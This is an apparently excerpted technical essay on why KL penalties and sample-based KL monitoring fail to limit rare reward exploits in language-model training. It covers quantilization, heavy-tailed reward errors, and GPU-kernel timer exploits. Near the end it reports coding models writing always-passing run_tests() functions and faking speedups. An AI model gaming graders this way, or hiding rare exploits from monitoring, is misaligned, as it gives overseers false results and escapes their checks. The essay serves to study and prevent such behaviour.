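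### What a larger budget permits

When the KL is several nats per response, an exploit can become common. Best-of-1,000 has a KL of 5.9 nats. If the base model cheats in one response in a billion, a trained model with the same KL could cheat in about 31% of its responses. Best-of-1,000 could cheat in at most one response in a million, because it makes no response more than 1,000 times as likely.

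The budgets in the chat experiment could raise the same behavior even further, to about 52% of responses at 10 nats and about 97% at 20 nats. A KL budget of this size limits rare exploits only if their base rates are far below one in a billion, or if training fails to find them.

### Estimating KL from 512 responses

According to Lambert's slides, developers estimate the KL from sampled responses and watch its curve during training. A very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model, but a rare exploit doesn't make the KL large.

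If a developer samples 512 responses from the model that cheats once in a thousand, the chance that none of them cheats is 0.999⁵¹², or 60%. When none does, each response has a log ratio of about −0.001, and so does the average.

| Cheating responses in the batch | Probability | Estimated KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | −0.001 |
| 1 | 30.7% | 0.026 |
| 2 | 7.9% | 0.053 |
| 3 or more | 1.5% | 0.080 or more |

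The estimate is right on average, but no single batch gives a value close to the true KL of 0.0128. Most batches give a slightly negative number, which a developer would reasonably attribute to noise. Estimating this KL to within about 10% would take more than 100,000 responses.

A popular alternative estimate is never negative. For each response, it divides the reference policy's probability by the optimized policy's, subtracts one, and adds the result to the standard estimate. This correction averages to zero over the optimized policy's responses, so it doesn't change the expected result. In a batch without cheating, the alternative estimate is 0.0000005 nats, which is positive but gives no more information about the exploit.

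The correction can also make the estimate worse. For Amini and colleagues' movie-review model, whose true KL was 6.76 nats, the non-negative estimate averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, while the plain estimate averaged 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16. They traced the problem to rare negative reviews that were much more likely under the reference policy than under the trained model. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* also warns that the non-negative estimate is unbiased only if the tokens came from the policy it is supposed to measure.

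Ordinary drift would make the exploit even harder to find. In Amini and colleagues' experiment, the KL estimate from one response to each of 512 prompts has a standard deviation of 0.16 nats, more than 12 times the exploit's entire contribution to KL. This implies that the log ratio of a single response typically varies by about 3.6 nats around the average for its prompt. In a model like that, a cheating response with a log ratio of 13.8 would be only about two standard deviations above the overall average of 6.76, so it wouldn't stand out much.

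### Finding the exploit without sampling it

Amini and colleagues use the exact next-token KL to reduce noise, but it can also reveal an exploit that never appears in the batch, because it includes tokens the model could have chosen but didn't. Suppose the first token determines whether the model cheats. The exact KL at that position is then 0.0128 nats, and one honest response would be enough to measure it, because every response includes that choice.

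Exact next-token KL is less helpful when few responses reach the point where the exploit could begin. Suppose both policies open the test file in 1% of responses, and the trained model cheats only after opening it, in one case in ten. A batch of 512 includes about five responses that open the file, each with an exact KL of 1.29 nats at the next step, and only 0.6% of batches miss the difference. But if both policies open the file in one response in a thousand, and the trained model always cheats afterward, 60% of batches miss it again.

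Amini and colleagues show that the exact calculation takes the same order of computing time as ordinary sampling, because the model already computes a probability for every possible next token. In their GPT-2 training experiments, the exact method produced 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL. To detect rare behavior, developers would also need to keep the value at each position, because averaging over thousands of tokens would hide the one that matters.

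For the exploit on rare prompts, the largest KL on any single prompt is more informative than the average. Only 5% of batches of 512 different prompts include a task with the unusual file format. In those batches, the average KL is about 0.1 nats, which looks harmless, but the maximum is 50 nats. In the other 95%, both are exactly zero. A developer would need about 30,000 different prompts for a 95% chance of including an affected one, and drawing more responses to the same 512 wouldn't help. The maximum is also sensitive to noise, because the largest of thousands of rough estimates will be high even if nothing is wrong. Computing exact next-token KL values, or sampling more responses to the suspicious prompts, would help distinguish a real change from an unlucky sample.

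#### Stein's lemma and small samples

Stein's lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, makes detection look easier than it is. Suppose a tester sees N independent responses and must decide whether they came from the trained model or the reference policy. The tester accepts a 5% chance of missing the trained model. By Stein's lemma, the smallest achievable false-alarm probability then shrinks roughly as exp(−N · KL) as N grows.

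For 512 responses at 0.0128 nats each, this formula gives a false-alarm probability of about 1 in 700. The actual probability is about 92%. Since 60% of the trained model's batches contain no cheating, a test that flags 95% of the trained model's batches must flag most of those without cheating. These look almost the same as the reference policy's batches, so the test flags a similar share of those too.

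With about 3,000 responses, the tester can raise an alarm if any of them cheats. This misses the trained model 5% of the time and gives false alarms about 3 times in a million. The test is excellent, but its false alarm rate is far higher than the 2 in 10¹⁷ or so that exp(−N · KL) would give. The lemma describes only the long-run rate, so we can't use it to choose a sample size for a rare exploit.

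#### Forecasting rare behavior

If testers know what an exploit looks like, they can give its text to both models and compute the probability that each would write it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this approach to predict failures too rare to appear in an ordinary evaluation. They call the probability that a prompt produces a given behavior the prompt's elicitation probability. In most of their misuse experiments, they measured the probability of a specific harmful answer or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model.

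The highest elicitation probabilities in a small set of prompts can help predict the highest in a much larger set. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability of at least one in 100 million, and the top 0.1% have at least one in a million. The negative log of the probability drops 25%, from 18.4 to 13.8. The method assumes the same proportional drop for each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The most dangerous prompt in 100,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 2,400. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest values in the evaluation set.

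They tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

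These results are encouraging for behavior that gradually becomes more likely across a range of prompts. They are less relevant to a sudden change like the one in the file-format example. A set of 1,000 prompts would contain none of the affected tasks 90% of the time, and testers couldn't use the results on unaffected prompts to predict what happens on the others. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small to capture the most extreme prompts. Their method also requires testers to specify the behavior in advance, which is hard if nobody has thought of the exploit.

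### What a small KL guarantees about averages

A small KL does limit how far the average proxy error can move. Wahi bounds the change by M · √(KL/2), where M is the width of the range of possible errors. The bound holds because, when a policy changes, the average of a quantity with range M can change by at most M times the total variation distance between the old policy and the new one, and Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by √(KL/2). Wahi applies the argument to prompts and responses together, so the bound also holds when the KL is averaged over prompts.

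At a KL of 0.0128 nats, the average error can change by at most 0.08M. The hypothetical exploit changes it by no more than about 0.001M, because only one response in a thousand is different, so the limit holds but is very loose. If the proxy reward and the true reward both run from 0 to 1, the error can range from −1 to 1, so M can be as large as 2 and the limit as large as 0.16.

For severe harm, M has to be at least as large as the worst-case damage. Suppose overwriting the results file sometimes destroys a customer's records, so that the average cheating response does $1 million of damage, and no response does more. The same inequality then applies with M equal to $1 million. The reference policy causes an average of a tenth of a cent of damage per response, and the trained model causes $1,000. Pinsker's inequality would allow an increase of up to $80,000 per response. For it to guarantee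 an increase of no more than $1, the KL would have to be below 0.000000000002 nats.

The two-class formula gives a much tighter limit than Pinsker's inequality when we know the behavior's base rate. If the base rate is one in a billion, a KL of 0.0128 nats limits the behavior to one response in a thousand, while Pinsker's inequality allows about 8%. But one in a thousand is still far too many if each such response does $1 million of damage.

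A scoring scale from 0 to 1 can hide a rare exploit because it may score a failed test and a destroyed database both as zero. The average score then barely moves when the exploit appears. Kwa and colleagues also describe a trade-off between how often a model exploits its reward and how extreme each exploit is. At a fixed KL, a policy can raise its proxy reward through more extreme exploits while those exploits become rarer or its ordinary responses get worse. If the proxy reward has no upper limit, very rare exploits can dominate its average.

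### Limiting how much more likely a response can become

A direct limit on the likelihood ratio would prevent the millionfold increase. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization, which sets such a limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the method. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and samples from the top fraction f in proportion to their base probabilities. For a language model, this is the filter that keeps the best-scoring fraction of responses. Its KL is log(1/f), and no response becomes more than 1/f times as likely.

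A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% has a KL of 4.6 nats, about 360 times that of the invented coding model. But it cheats in at most one response in 10 million, at least 10,000 times less often than the coding model. A developer who chose the model with the lower average KL would therefore get the one that cheats more.

The limit on the ratio also limits expected damage, even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous. Suppose each action does some unknown amount of damage, which is never negative. The quantilizer gives each action at most 1/f times its base probability, so its expected damage is at most 1/f times the base distribution's. In MIRI's examples, a top-10% quantilizer has at most 10 times the base distribution's expected damage, and a top-1% quantilizer has at most 100 times. Taylor proved that quantilization gets the highest expected utility possible under this kind of limit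 on damage.

In the $1 million example, the top-1% quantilizer causes at most 10 cents of expected damage per response, compared with $1,000 for the trained model. This protection depends on the reference policy being safe. If the reference policy did $10 of damage per response on average, the same quantilizer could do $1,000.

#### When quantilization helps

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when this guarantee holds. He splits true performance into the reward the agent is given and a hidden part that the reward omits. Human demonstrations supply the base distribution, and their average hidden loss is at most k. If the hidden part can only lower performance, a quantilizer's average true performance is at least its average measured reward minus k/f. With k = 0.5 and f = 10%, the average hidden loss is at most 5.

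The guarantee weakens if actions can also have hidden benefits that the reward doesn't measure. Demonstrations might have an acceptable average because a few very good actions make up for some very bad ones. A quantilizer that keeps only the actions with high measured reward could discard the good ones and keep the bad ones. If hidden benefits can be as large as c, the guaranteed performance falls by a further c(1 − f)/f, or 9c at f = 10%. Carey proves that with no limit on hidden benefits or losses, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

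He also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. In each, an agent trained to maximize the given reward scored highly on it but did badly on the intended task. The quantilizers did better than these agents in all three tasks, but they substantially beat plain imitation only in hopping, with f = 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. The experiments therefore support quantilization over unrestricted optimization but give little reason to prefer it to imitation. The learned agents only approximated true quantilizers, which may explain part of the gap.

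#### What the limits cost

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) notes that a quantilizer may have to give up a lot of measured reward, but argues that the quantilizer's true reward may often be higher than an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent's. The strength of the quantilizer's guarantees depends heavily on assumptions such as how common high-reward states are.

Repeated choices also weaken the limit. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent samples from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps, a sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. A language model would therefore have to quantilize whole responses instead of individual tokens, and whole conversations if an exploit could develop over several turns.

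A developer can build a quantilizer by drawing many responses and picking randomly among the best, but training a model to behave like one is harder. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, called this an open problem. Ordinary drift alone would exceed most limits on how many times more likely training can make a response. In Huan and colleagues' math training, which reached 42 nats, a typical solution became around 10¹⁸ times more likely. A limit of 100 times would have ruled out that training run, including its harmless changes in wording.

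A bounded reward can limit the ratio without a separate rule if training reaches the best policy under a KL penalty. If each response gets a single reward between 0 and 1 and beta is 0.1, no response can become more than e¹⁰, or 22,026, times as likely. The one-in-a-billion exploit would then appear in fewer than 1 in 45,000 responses. Halving beta raises the limit on the ratio to about 485 million. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proves a similar limit for a method that applies a reward at every token. With at most T tokens and rewards between 0 and B, the log ratio is at most TB/beta. For 1,000 tokens, a maximum reward of 1 and a beta of 0.1, this limit is 10,000 nats, which is too high to offer practical protection.

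Rewarding responses that the reference policy finds reasonably likely is more practical, but it reduces the gains from training. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tests CALIF, which gives a bonus to responses whose likelihood under the reference policy falls within a chosen range. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen model's instruction-following score by 19.22 points, but its response-quality score fell from 3.98 to 2.16. CALIF raised the instruction-following score by only 6.56 points and kept quality at 4.01. Without the lower end of the range, quality fell to 2.16 again. The bonus discourages unlikely responses but doesn't strictly cap how often the model gives them, so a rare exploit could persist if it earned enough reward.

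Developers could instead limit the KL on each prompt. In the file-format example, a limit of 10 nats would rule out the 50-nat change, but the trained model could still give a response with a base rate of e⁻⁵⁰ in about 21% of its answers to affected prompts. A limit of 1 nat would reduce this to about 2%, but it would also prevent useful changes. For example, a model that refuses 1% of harmful requests could learn to refuse only about 36% of them. A likelihood-ratio limit of 100 would let that model refuse every time while keeping a one-in-a-billion exploit to at most one in 10 million. Either limit has to hold on untested prompts too, and sampling can't confirm that it does.

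## Heavy-tailed reward errors: high reward at almost zero KL

A rare exploit barely moves the average score if no response can score above 1, but if scores have no upper limit, one response in 100,000 can outweigh all the others. At NeurIPS in December 2024, Kwa and colleagues presented a proof that for some reward distributions with no upper limit, a policy can reach any average proxy reward, however high, with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

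### Heavy and light tails

The theorem applies when rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed. The reward distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive number a, e^(at) · P(R > t) grows without limit as t increases, where P(R > t) is the probability that a response from that policy earns a reward above t. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

One heavy-tailed example is P(R > t) = t⁻² for t ≥ 1. Doubling the threshold t makes R a quarter as likely to exceed it, whether t goes from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. A light-tailed example is P(R > t) = e⁻ᵗ, where adding 10 to t makes R about 22,000 times less likely to exceed it. A normal distribution has even lighter tails.

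### The theorem in numbers

Suppose rewards follow the t⁻² distribution, which has an average of 2. For a high threshold t, we raise the probability of exceeding t to 10/t, keeping relative probabilities the same among the responses above t and among those below it. Responses above t have an average reward of 2t, so the overall average rises by about (10/t) · 2t = 20, whatever the threshold. By the two-class formula, the KL is about (10/t) · (log(10t) − 1). The logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises.

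| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference policy | Chance after the change | KL in nats | Rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0105 | 20 |
| 10⁶ | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 20 |
| 10⁶ | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 | 2,000 |
| 10⁸ | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0027 | 20,000 |

The last two rows use a constant larger than 10. In general, raising the probability to c/t adds about 2c to the average reward in this example, and the KL still goes to zero as t grows.

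The proof by Kwa and colleagues follows the same steps for any heavy-tailed distribution. The KL is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(R > t)), and the logarithm eventually drops below any fixed multiple of t, so this bound approaches zero as t grows. With the exponential tail e⁻ᵗ, the logarithm is exactly t, so raising the probability of exceeding t to 10/t takes about 10 nats at any high threshold and adds only 10 to the average reward.

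A language model can represent such a policy. The reward depends only on the finished text, so we can multiply the probability of every response above the threshold by one factor and that of every response below it by another, then compute the next-token probabilities that produce this distribution. The KL in the table is therefore total KL, and limiting it doesn't rule out such a policy.

Best-of-n can't produce these policies, because it can make a response at most n times as likely. If the reward exceeds t with probability t⁻², best-of-2 has a KL of 0.19 nats and raises the average reward only from 2 to 2.67. Best-of-1,000 raises it to about 56, but its KL is 5.9 nats.

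### What happens to true quality

A small KL limits how much a policy can raise the mean of any light-tailed quantity. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which gave the square-root bound for thin tails, depends on the average of exp(λ(r − mean)) under the reference policy. If rewards are light-tailed, this average is finite for small positive λ, and the bound on the gain goes to zero as the KL does. If rewards are heavy-tailed, the average is infinite for every positive λ, so the inequality gives no bound. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the gain is at most 0.15 at a KL of 0.0105 nats and 0.017 at 0.00015 nats.

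Suppose the proxy reward is true quality plus an error, where quality is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed. Some policies then have enormous proxy rewards at almost zero KL, but their average quality is about the same as the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart." The name somewhat overstates the result, since quality doesn't collapse. But according to a companion post, *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, average quality could fall without limit if quality can itself be extremely low.

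Kwa and colleagues also proved that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the best policy under a KL penalty reaches any level of quality as beta approaches zero. That policy reweights outputs by exp(proxy reward/beta), which splits into exp(quality/beta) times exp(error/beta). Because error is independent of quality, the error factor doesn't change how quality is distributed, so the policy improves quality exactly as much as it would without the error, though at a higher KL.

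For example, suppose quality and error both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. At a beta of 0.5, average quality rises by 2 standard deviations and the KL is 4 nats, half of which comes from selecting for error. A reward with no error would raise average quality by 2.8 standard deviations at the same KL.

Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors differ in the same way when a filter keeps only the responses with the highest proxy reward. Here quality is normally distributed and independent of the error, and the figures are gains in quality, measured in standard deviations.

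| Filter keeps | KL in nats | Normal error | Error with a t⁻² tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 4.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 2.8 | 0.02 |

With the heavy-tailed error, stricter selection undoes most of the improvement, because almost every response at the top is there because of a huge error. A filter limits how much more likely any response can become, so it prevents the extreme policies in the theorem, but it can still do almost nothing to improve quality.

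### Tests on reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller OpenAssistant reward model based on Pythia 1.4B. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat, each up to 133 tokens long.

The Pythia-based model's scores looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama responses. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and included an outlier, but they were also consistent with a light tail. The Llama responses are the more relevant test, because the theorem depends on rewards under the reference policy, and developers don't start from a model that writes random tokens.

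The theorem's policies get their reward from responses that appear once in 100 million tries, and a sample of 16,000 is too small to reveal much about them. The researchers therefore also ran an automated search for sequences with high Starling scores. The best one was the string mentioned earlier, which takes 13.35 nats to use in 1% of responses. It scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's ordinary responses, so the average reward would rise by 0.01 · (2.24 + 0.33), or about 0.026. The paper's printed arithmetic has a wrong sign in each calculation, but its final figures are right.

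The exploit therefore takes about 520 nats per point of reward, whereas the first policy in the table of t⁻² rewards gained 20 points with a KL of a hundredth of a nat. If Starling's scores are normally distributed, a filter with a KL of 13.35 nats would raise the average by 4.9 standard deviations, so this exploit is a very poor use of a KL budget. An exploit needs little KL per point of reward when its reward is large compared with the log of its improbability. The search produced text about as improbable as random tokens, roughly 10 nats per token, and the reward was modest.

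The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the paper doesn't rule out heavier tails elsewhere. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found much higher scores by training models, without a KL penalty, to produce nonsense that a top-ranked reward model would score highly. The outputs of its two methods averaged 33.6 and 43.8, compared with 17.5 for answers from GPT-5 and −3.4 for random tokens, so sampling random text would not have shown how high the scores could go. But replacing 1% of the GPT-5 answers with outputs from the higher-scoring method would raise the average by only about 0.26, so the result isn't evidence of a tail heavy enough for the theorem.

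Strictly speaking, no reward model can have a heavy tail, because a model with a finite context window accepts only finitely many inputs and so has a maximum score. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and fit a heavy-tailed curve over their range. A low maximum greatly limits the gain from rare exploits. If no reward can exceed 100, an exploit in one response in 1,000 can add at most about 0.1 to the average, compared with a gain of 20 in the t⁻² example.

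### Errors that depend on quality

Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall as optimization continued, but under the positive theorem, light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't cause this. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors in real reward models aren't independent of quality. They also say OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the light-tailed open models they tested.

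The assumption that error is independent of quality is hard to weaken. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality has a standard normal distribution and the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only responses with quality between -1 and 1 have any error. Responses with extremely high proxy rewards are then almost always mediocre ones with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say that average quality returns to zero as selection becomes stricter. By my calculation it approaches 1, because responses with quality near 1 need slightly less error to reach the threshold. Either way, stricter selection eventually stops improving average quality, even though quality and error both have light tails.

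Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out two cases without assuming independence. When quality and error are jointly normal, selecting for a very high proxy reward m gives an average quality of about

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of quality, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. They assume that quality varies more than the error, which makes this fraction positive, so quality keeps rising. If the error varies more, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of proxy reward lowers average quality by a quarter of a point. Light tails alone therefore don't make a reward safe to optimize.

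Their other case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when quality is lower. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. This case is an example of the strong form. In one version, quality averages 1 and can't be negative, and the error has the same t⁻² tail as before. Keeping only responses with a proxy reward above 100 reduces average quality to about 0.0001, whereas it would stay near 1 if the error were independent of quality. This selection uses about 9 nats of KL divergence, though. Quality is light-tailed here, so a policy very close to the reference policy can't lower it much.

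### Rewards without a natural ceiling

Kwa and colleagues expect heavy tails to be more likely in rewards that come from the outside world, such as financial returns. The companion post adds two more examples, exploits of physics simulators that can produce values thousands of times larger than normal and judges who can be persuaded to give an extremely high score on an open-ended scale.

Some developers have recently used a reward of this kind to train models to write fast GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The reward is based on the measured speedup, which is the old running time divided by the new one, so an exploit that brings the measured time close to zero can make the reward enormous. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents whose reported speedups sometimes exceeded 1,000 times because their code could return stored results after the first run.

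*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used speedup as the reward. Over 250 tasks, the final model had a median speedup of 1.42, a mean of 3.12 and a maximum of 120. The kernel with the maximum speedup adds 0.48 to the mean. In an earlier version, 82 of the 250 programs had exploited the timer by moving work to where it wasn't measured, which brought the reported overall speedup to 18. These figures suggest a heavy tail but don't establish one in the theorem's sense, because they describe trained models on different tasks, and the theorem is about the distribution of rewards under the reference policy.

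The reward formula determines how much a fake speedup matters. In *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a correct program earns 1 point, plus its speedup, plus up to 1 point for improving the parts of the code that take the most time. A fake speedup of 1,000 that passed the correctness check would earn at least 1,001 points, while a real speedup of 1.5 would earn at most 3.5. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) instead bases its speed bonus on the squared logarithm of the speedup and caps it at 1.5 points. The bonus reaches the cap at a speedup of 4, so a speedup of 1,000 earns no more than a speedup of 4. The logarithm alone wouldn't remove the heavy tail, because the squared logarithm of a quantity with a t⁻² tail is still heavy-tailed.

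Li and colleagues also clipped each reward to within 1.5 standard deviations of the average. Clipping is a simple remedy for measurement errors and exploits, but it can remove information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its reward excluded very large gains and losses, the agent would have no incentive to pursue those gains or avoid those losses.

### Whether training finds these policies

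The theorem guarantees that a policy with high reward and tiny KL exists, but a KL penalty doesn't steer training toward it. With a heavy-tailed reward, reward minus beta times KL has no maximum. At a beta of 0.1, a policy with an average reward of a million and a KL of 50 nats scores far higher on this objective than one with a reward of 20 and a KL of 0.00015. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely grow together, and that quality might improve as they do. Training also has to sample the extreme responses first, and in the second row of the table the reference policy produces one only once in a trillion tries.

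In a small experiment, Kwa and colleagues ran PPO with an artificially heavy-tailed reward. The model wrote reasonable text at first but later filled its responses with the word "the." They point out that the result depends on training settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it. The degenerate model is also quite unlike the policies in the theorem, which behave like the reference policy almost all the time.

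Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, ran a larger test. They note that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tail heavier by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. At the 8th power, a score of 3 becomes 6,561 while a score of 1 stays the same. This doesn't change the ranking of responses, so best-of-n would return the same ones, but GRPO is sensitive to the size of rewards. When they trained with GRPO and a KL penalty on the heavier-tailed rewards, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The collapse came as the policy moved farther from the reference policy, so it looks more like the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues found than like a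 failure at near-zero KL.

They propose replacing KL with a higher-order Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large likelihood ratios. In the t⁻² example, the KL falls from 0.0105 to 0.00015 nats between the first and second rows of the table, but the Rényi divergence of order 3 rises from 8.1 to 10.4 nats. They prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in average reward for a family of tails that includes some heavier than any exponential. Power laws such as t⁻² fall outside that family, but a standard inequality gives a finite limit on the gain for t⁻² at any order above 2.

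In the GRPO runs, Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 avoided the collapse, and the stronger model's score typically rose and leveled off. But the comparison favors the Rényi penalties because every run used a beta of 1. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL between the same two policies, so the same beta restrains training at least as much and usually more. A fairer test would also try larger betas for KL, to separate the effect of the type of divergence from that of a stronger penalty.

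## Coding models trained with and without a KL penalty

Rewards for code usually have a ceiling, because a program can do no better than pass all its tests. The ceiling rules out the enormous scores that make heavy-tailed errors dangerous, but a model can still come to rely mostly on exploits. A KL penalty may not prevent this, and some developers of recent coding models have dropped the penalty.

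### The policy that a KL penalty favors

With a KL penalty, the quantity to maximize for each prompt is

Σ π(y) · R(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ρ(y) ),

where R(y) is the proxy reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy with a Lagrange multiplier. Moving a little probability from one response to another changes this total by the difference between their values of R(y) − β · (log(π(y)/ρ(y)) + 1). At the maximum no such move can help, so the value must be the same for every response. Solving for π gives the rule already used in the refusal example:

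π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), a paper on agents that work in a command-line terminal, gives an identity that confirms this. The total equals β · log Z minus β times the KL of π from π*. Since KL is never negative, no policy can beat π*.

Suppose an exploit has a base rate of one in a million and gets a reward of 1, while every other response gets 0. With a beta of 0.05, the odds of the exploit rise by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, from one in a million to about 485 to 1. The exploit then makes up 99.8% of responses. The KL is 13.8 nats, so the penalty is 0.69, well below the gain in reward of almost 1.

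With a beta of 0.1, the exploit would make up only 2.2% of responses. It would make up half of responses if beta were about 1/log(1/base rate), which is 0.072 here. Developers rarely know an exploit's base rate, so they can't tell whether their beta is above or below this threshold.

### Equal rewards keep the old proportions

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

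π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = ρ(y₁)/ρ(y₂) · exp( (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β ).

If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference policy. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) similarly states that the best policy changes how common each reward level is but keeps the original proportions of responses within each level.

This is a disadvantage on hard problems. Suppose the reference policy finds an exploit once in 1,000 tries and an honest solution once in 100,000, and both earn a reward of 1.

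| Beta | Exploit | Honest solution | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.003% | 99.7% |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 0.13% | 87.0% |
| 0.1 | 94.8% | 0.95% | 4.3% |
| 0.05 | 99.0% | 0.99% | 0.0002% |

Beta determines how many responses earn the reward, but in every row 99% of the rewarded responses are exploits. A stronger penalty therefore reduces cheating and honest success by the same proportion.

A small difference in reward can make an honest solution as common as an exploit, which the KL penalty can't do by itself. If the exploit starts out 100 times as common, then at a beta of 0.05 the honest solution becomes equally common when its reward is 0.23 higher, because 0.05 · log 100 is 0.23. At a beta of 0.1, its reward would have to be 0.46 higher. A stronger KL penalty therefore reduces the effect of a reward that already slightly favors honest solutions.

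He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, derive the same ratio for image generators and note another drawback. A good image that the reference policy rarely produces stays rare compared with an ordinary one that earns the same reward. The same applies to an original solution to a programming problem.

### How training departs from the optimum

These formulas describe the best possible policy, which a real run may never reach, partly because it can reinforce only the responses it samples. A run with 200 updates of 256 responses each draws 51,200 responses, so if the probabilities didn't change, an exploit with a base rate of one in a million would have only a 5% chance of appearing.

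On the hard problem, sampling favors the exploit even more than the optimum does. The first rewarded response has a 99% chance of being an exploit. In a simple model where each response has its own adjustable score, a response's average policy-gradient update is proportional to how often it occurs, so the exploit's score initially rises 100 times as fast as the honest solution's, and the exploit's share of rewarded responses climbs above 99%.

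A language model doesn't adjust each response separately, so what it learns on one problem affects its responses to others. This can favor either honest solutions or cheating. Practice on easy problems may make honest solutions to hard ones more common. But each problem needs its own honest solution, while a trick that makes the testing program accept wrong code often works unchanged on all of them.

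The penalty also does little at the start of training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with unreliable verifiers as a choice between good and bad responses. In one version of its model, the penalty pulls the log odds of a bad response back toward their original value at a rate of beta times the distance they have moved, so there is no pull before training begins. With a beta of 0.05, the pull balances a steady upward push of 1 only after the log odds have risen by 20, which is again the optimum.

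When beta is zero, the objective no longer depends on the base model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Any policy that always passes then gets the same score, whether it passes honestly or through exploits. The mix of honest solutions and exploits depends on the path that training takes.

### An experiment with a grader that models can fool

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a KL penalty on a coding task with a known loophole. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The setup came from a 2025 LessWrong post by ariaw, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda. Each problem states that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the model's solution. The grader also accepts a version of run_tests() written by the model if it runs without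 an error, so an empty test earns the same reward as a correct program.

The researchers trained the model for 200 updates with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the request) that described it as an expert Python programmer. They then tested it on 150 new problems under several system prompts, including one with an instruction not to hack the reward. They counted a response as an exploit if it contained a wrong solution and defined a test that always passes.

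| Training method | Correct, training prompt | Exploits, training prompt | Correct, anti-hacking prompt | Exploits, anti-hacking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% | 44.0% | 53.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% | 37.8% | 39.1% |
| Persona-preserving regularization | 44.2% | 0.2% | 44.9% | 0.0% |

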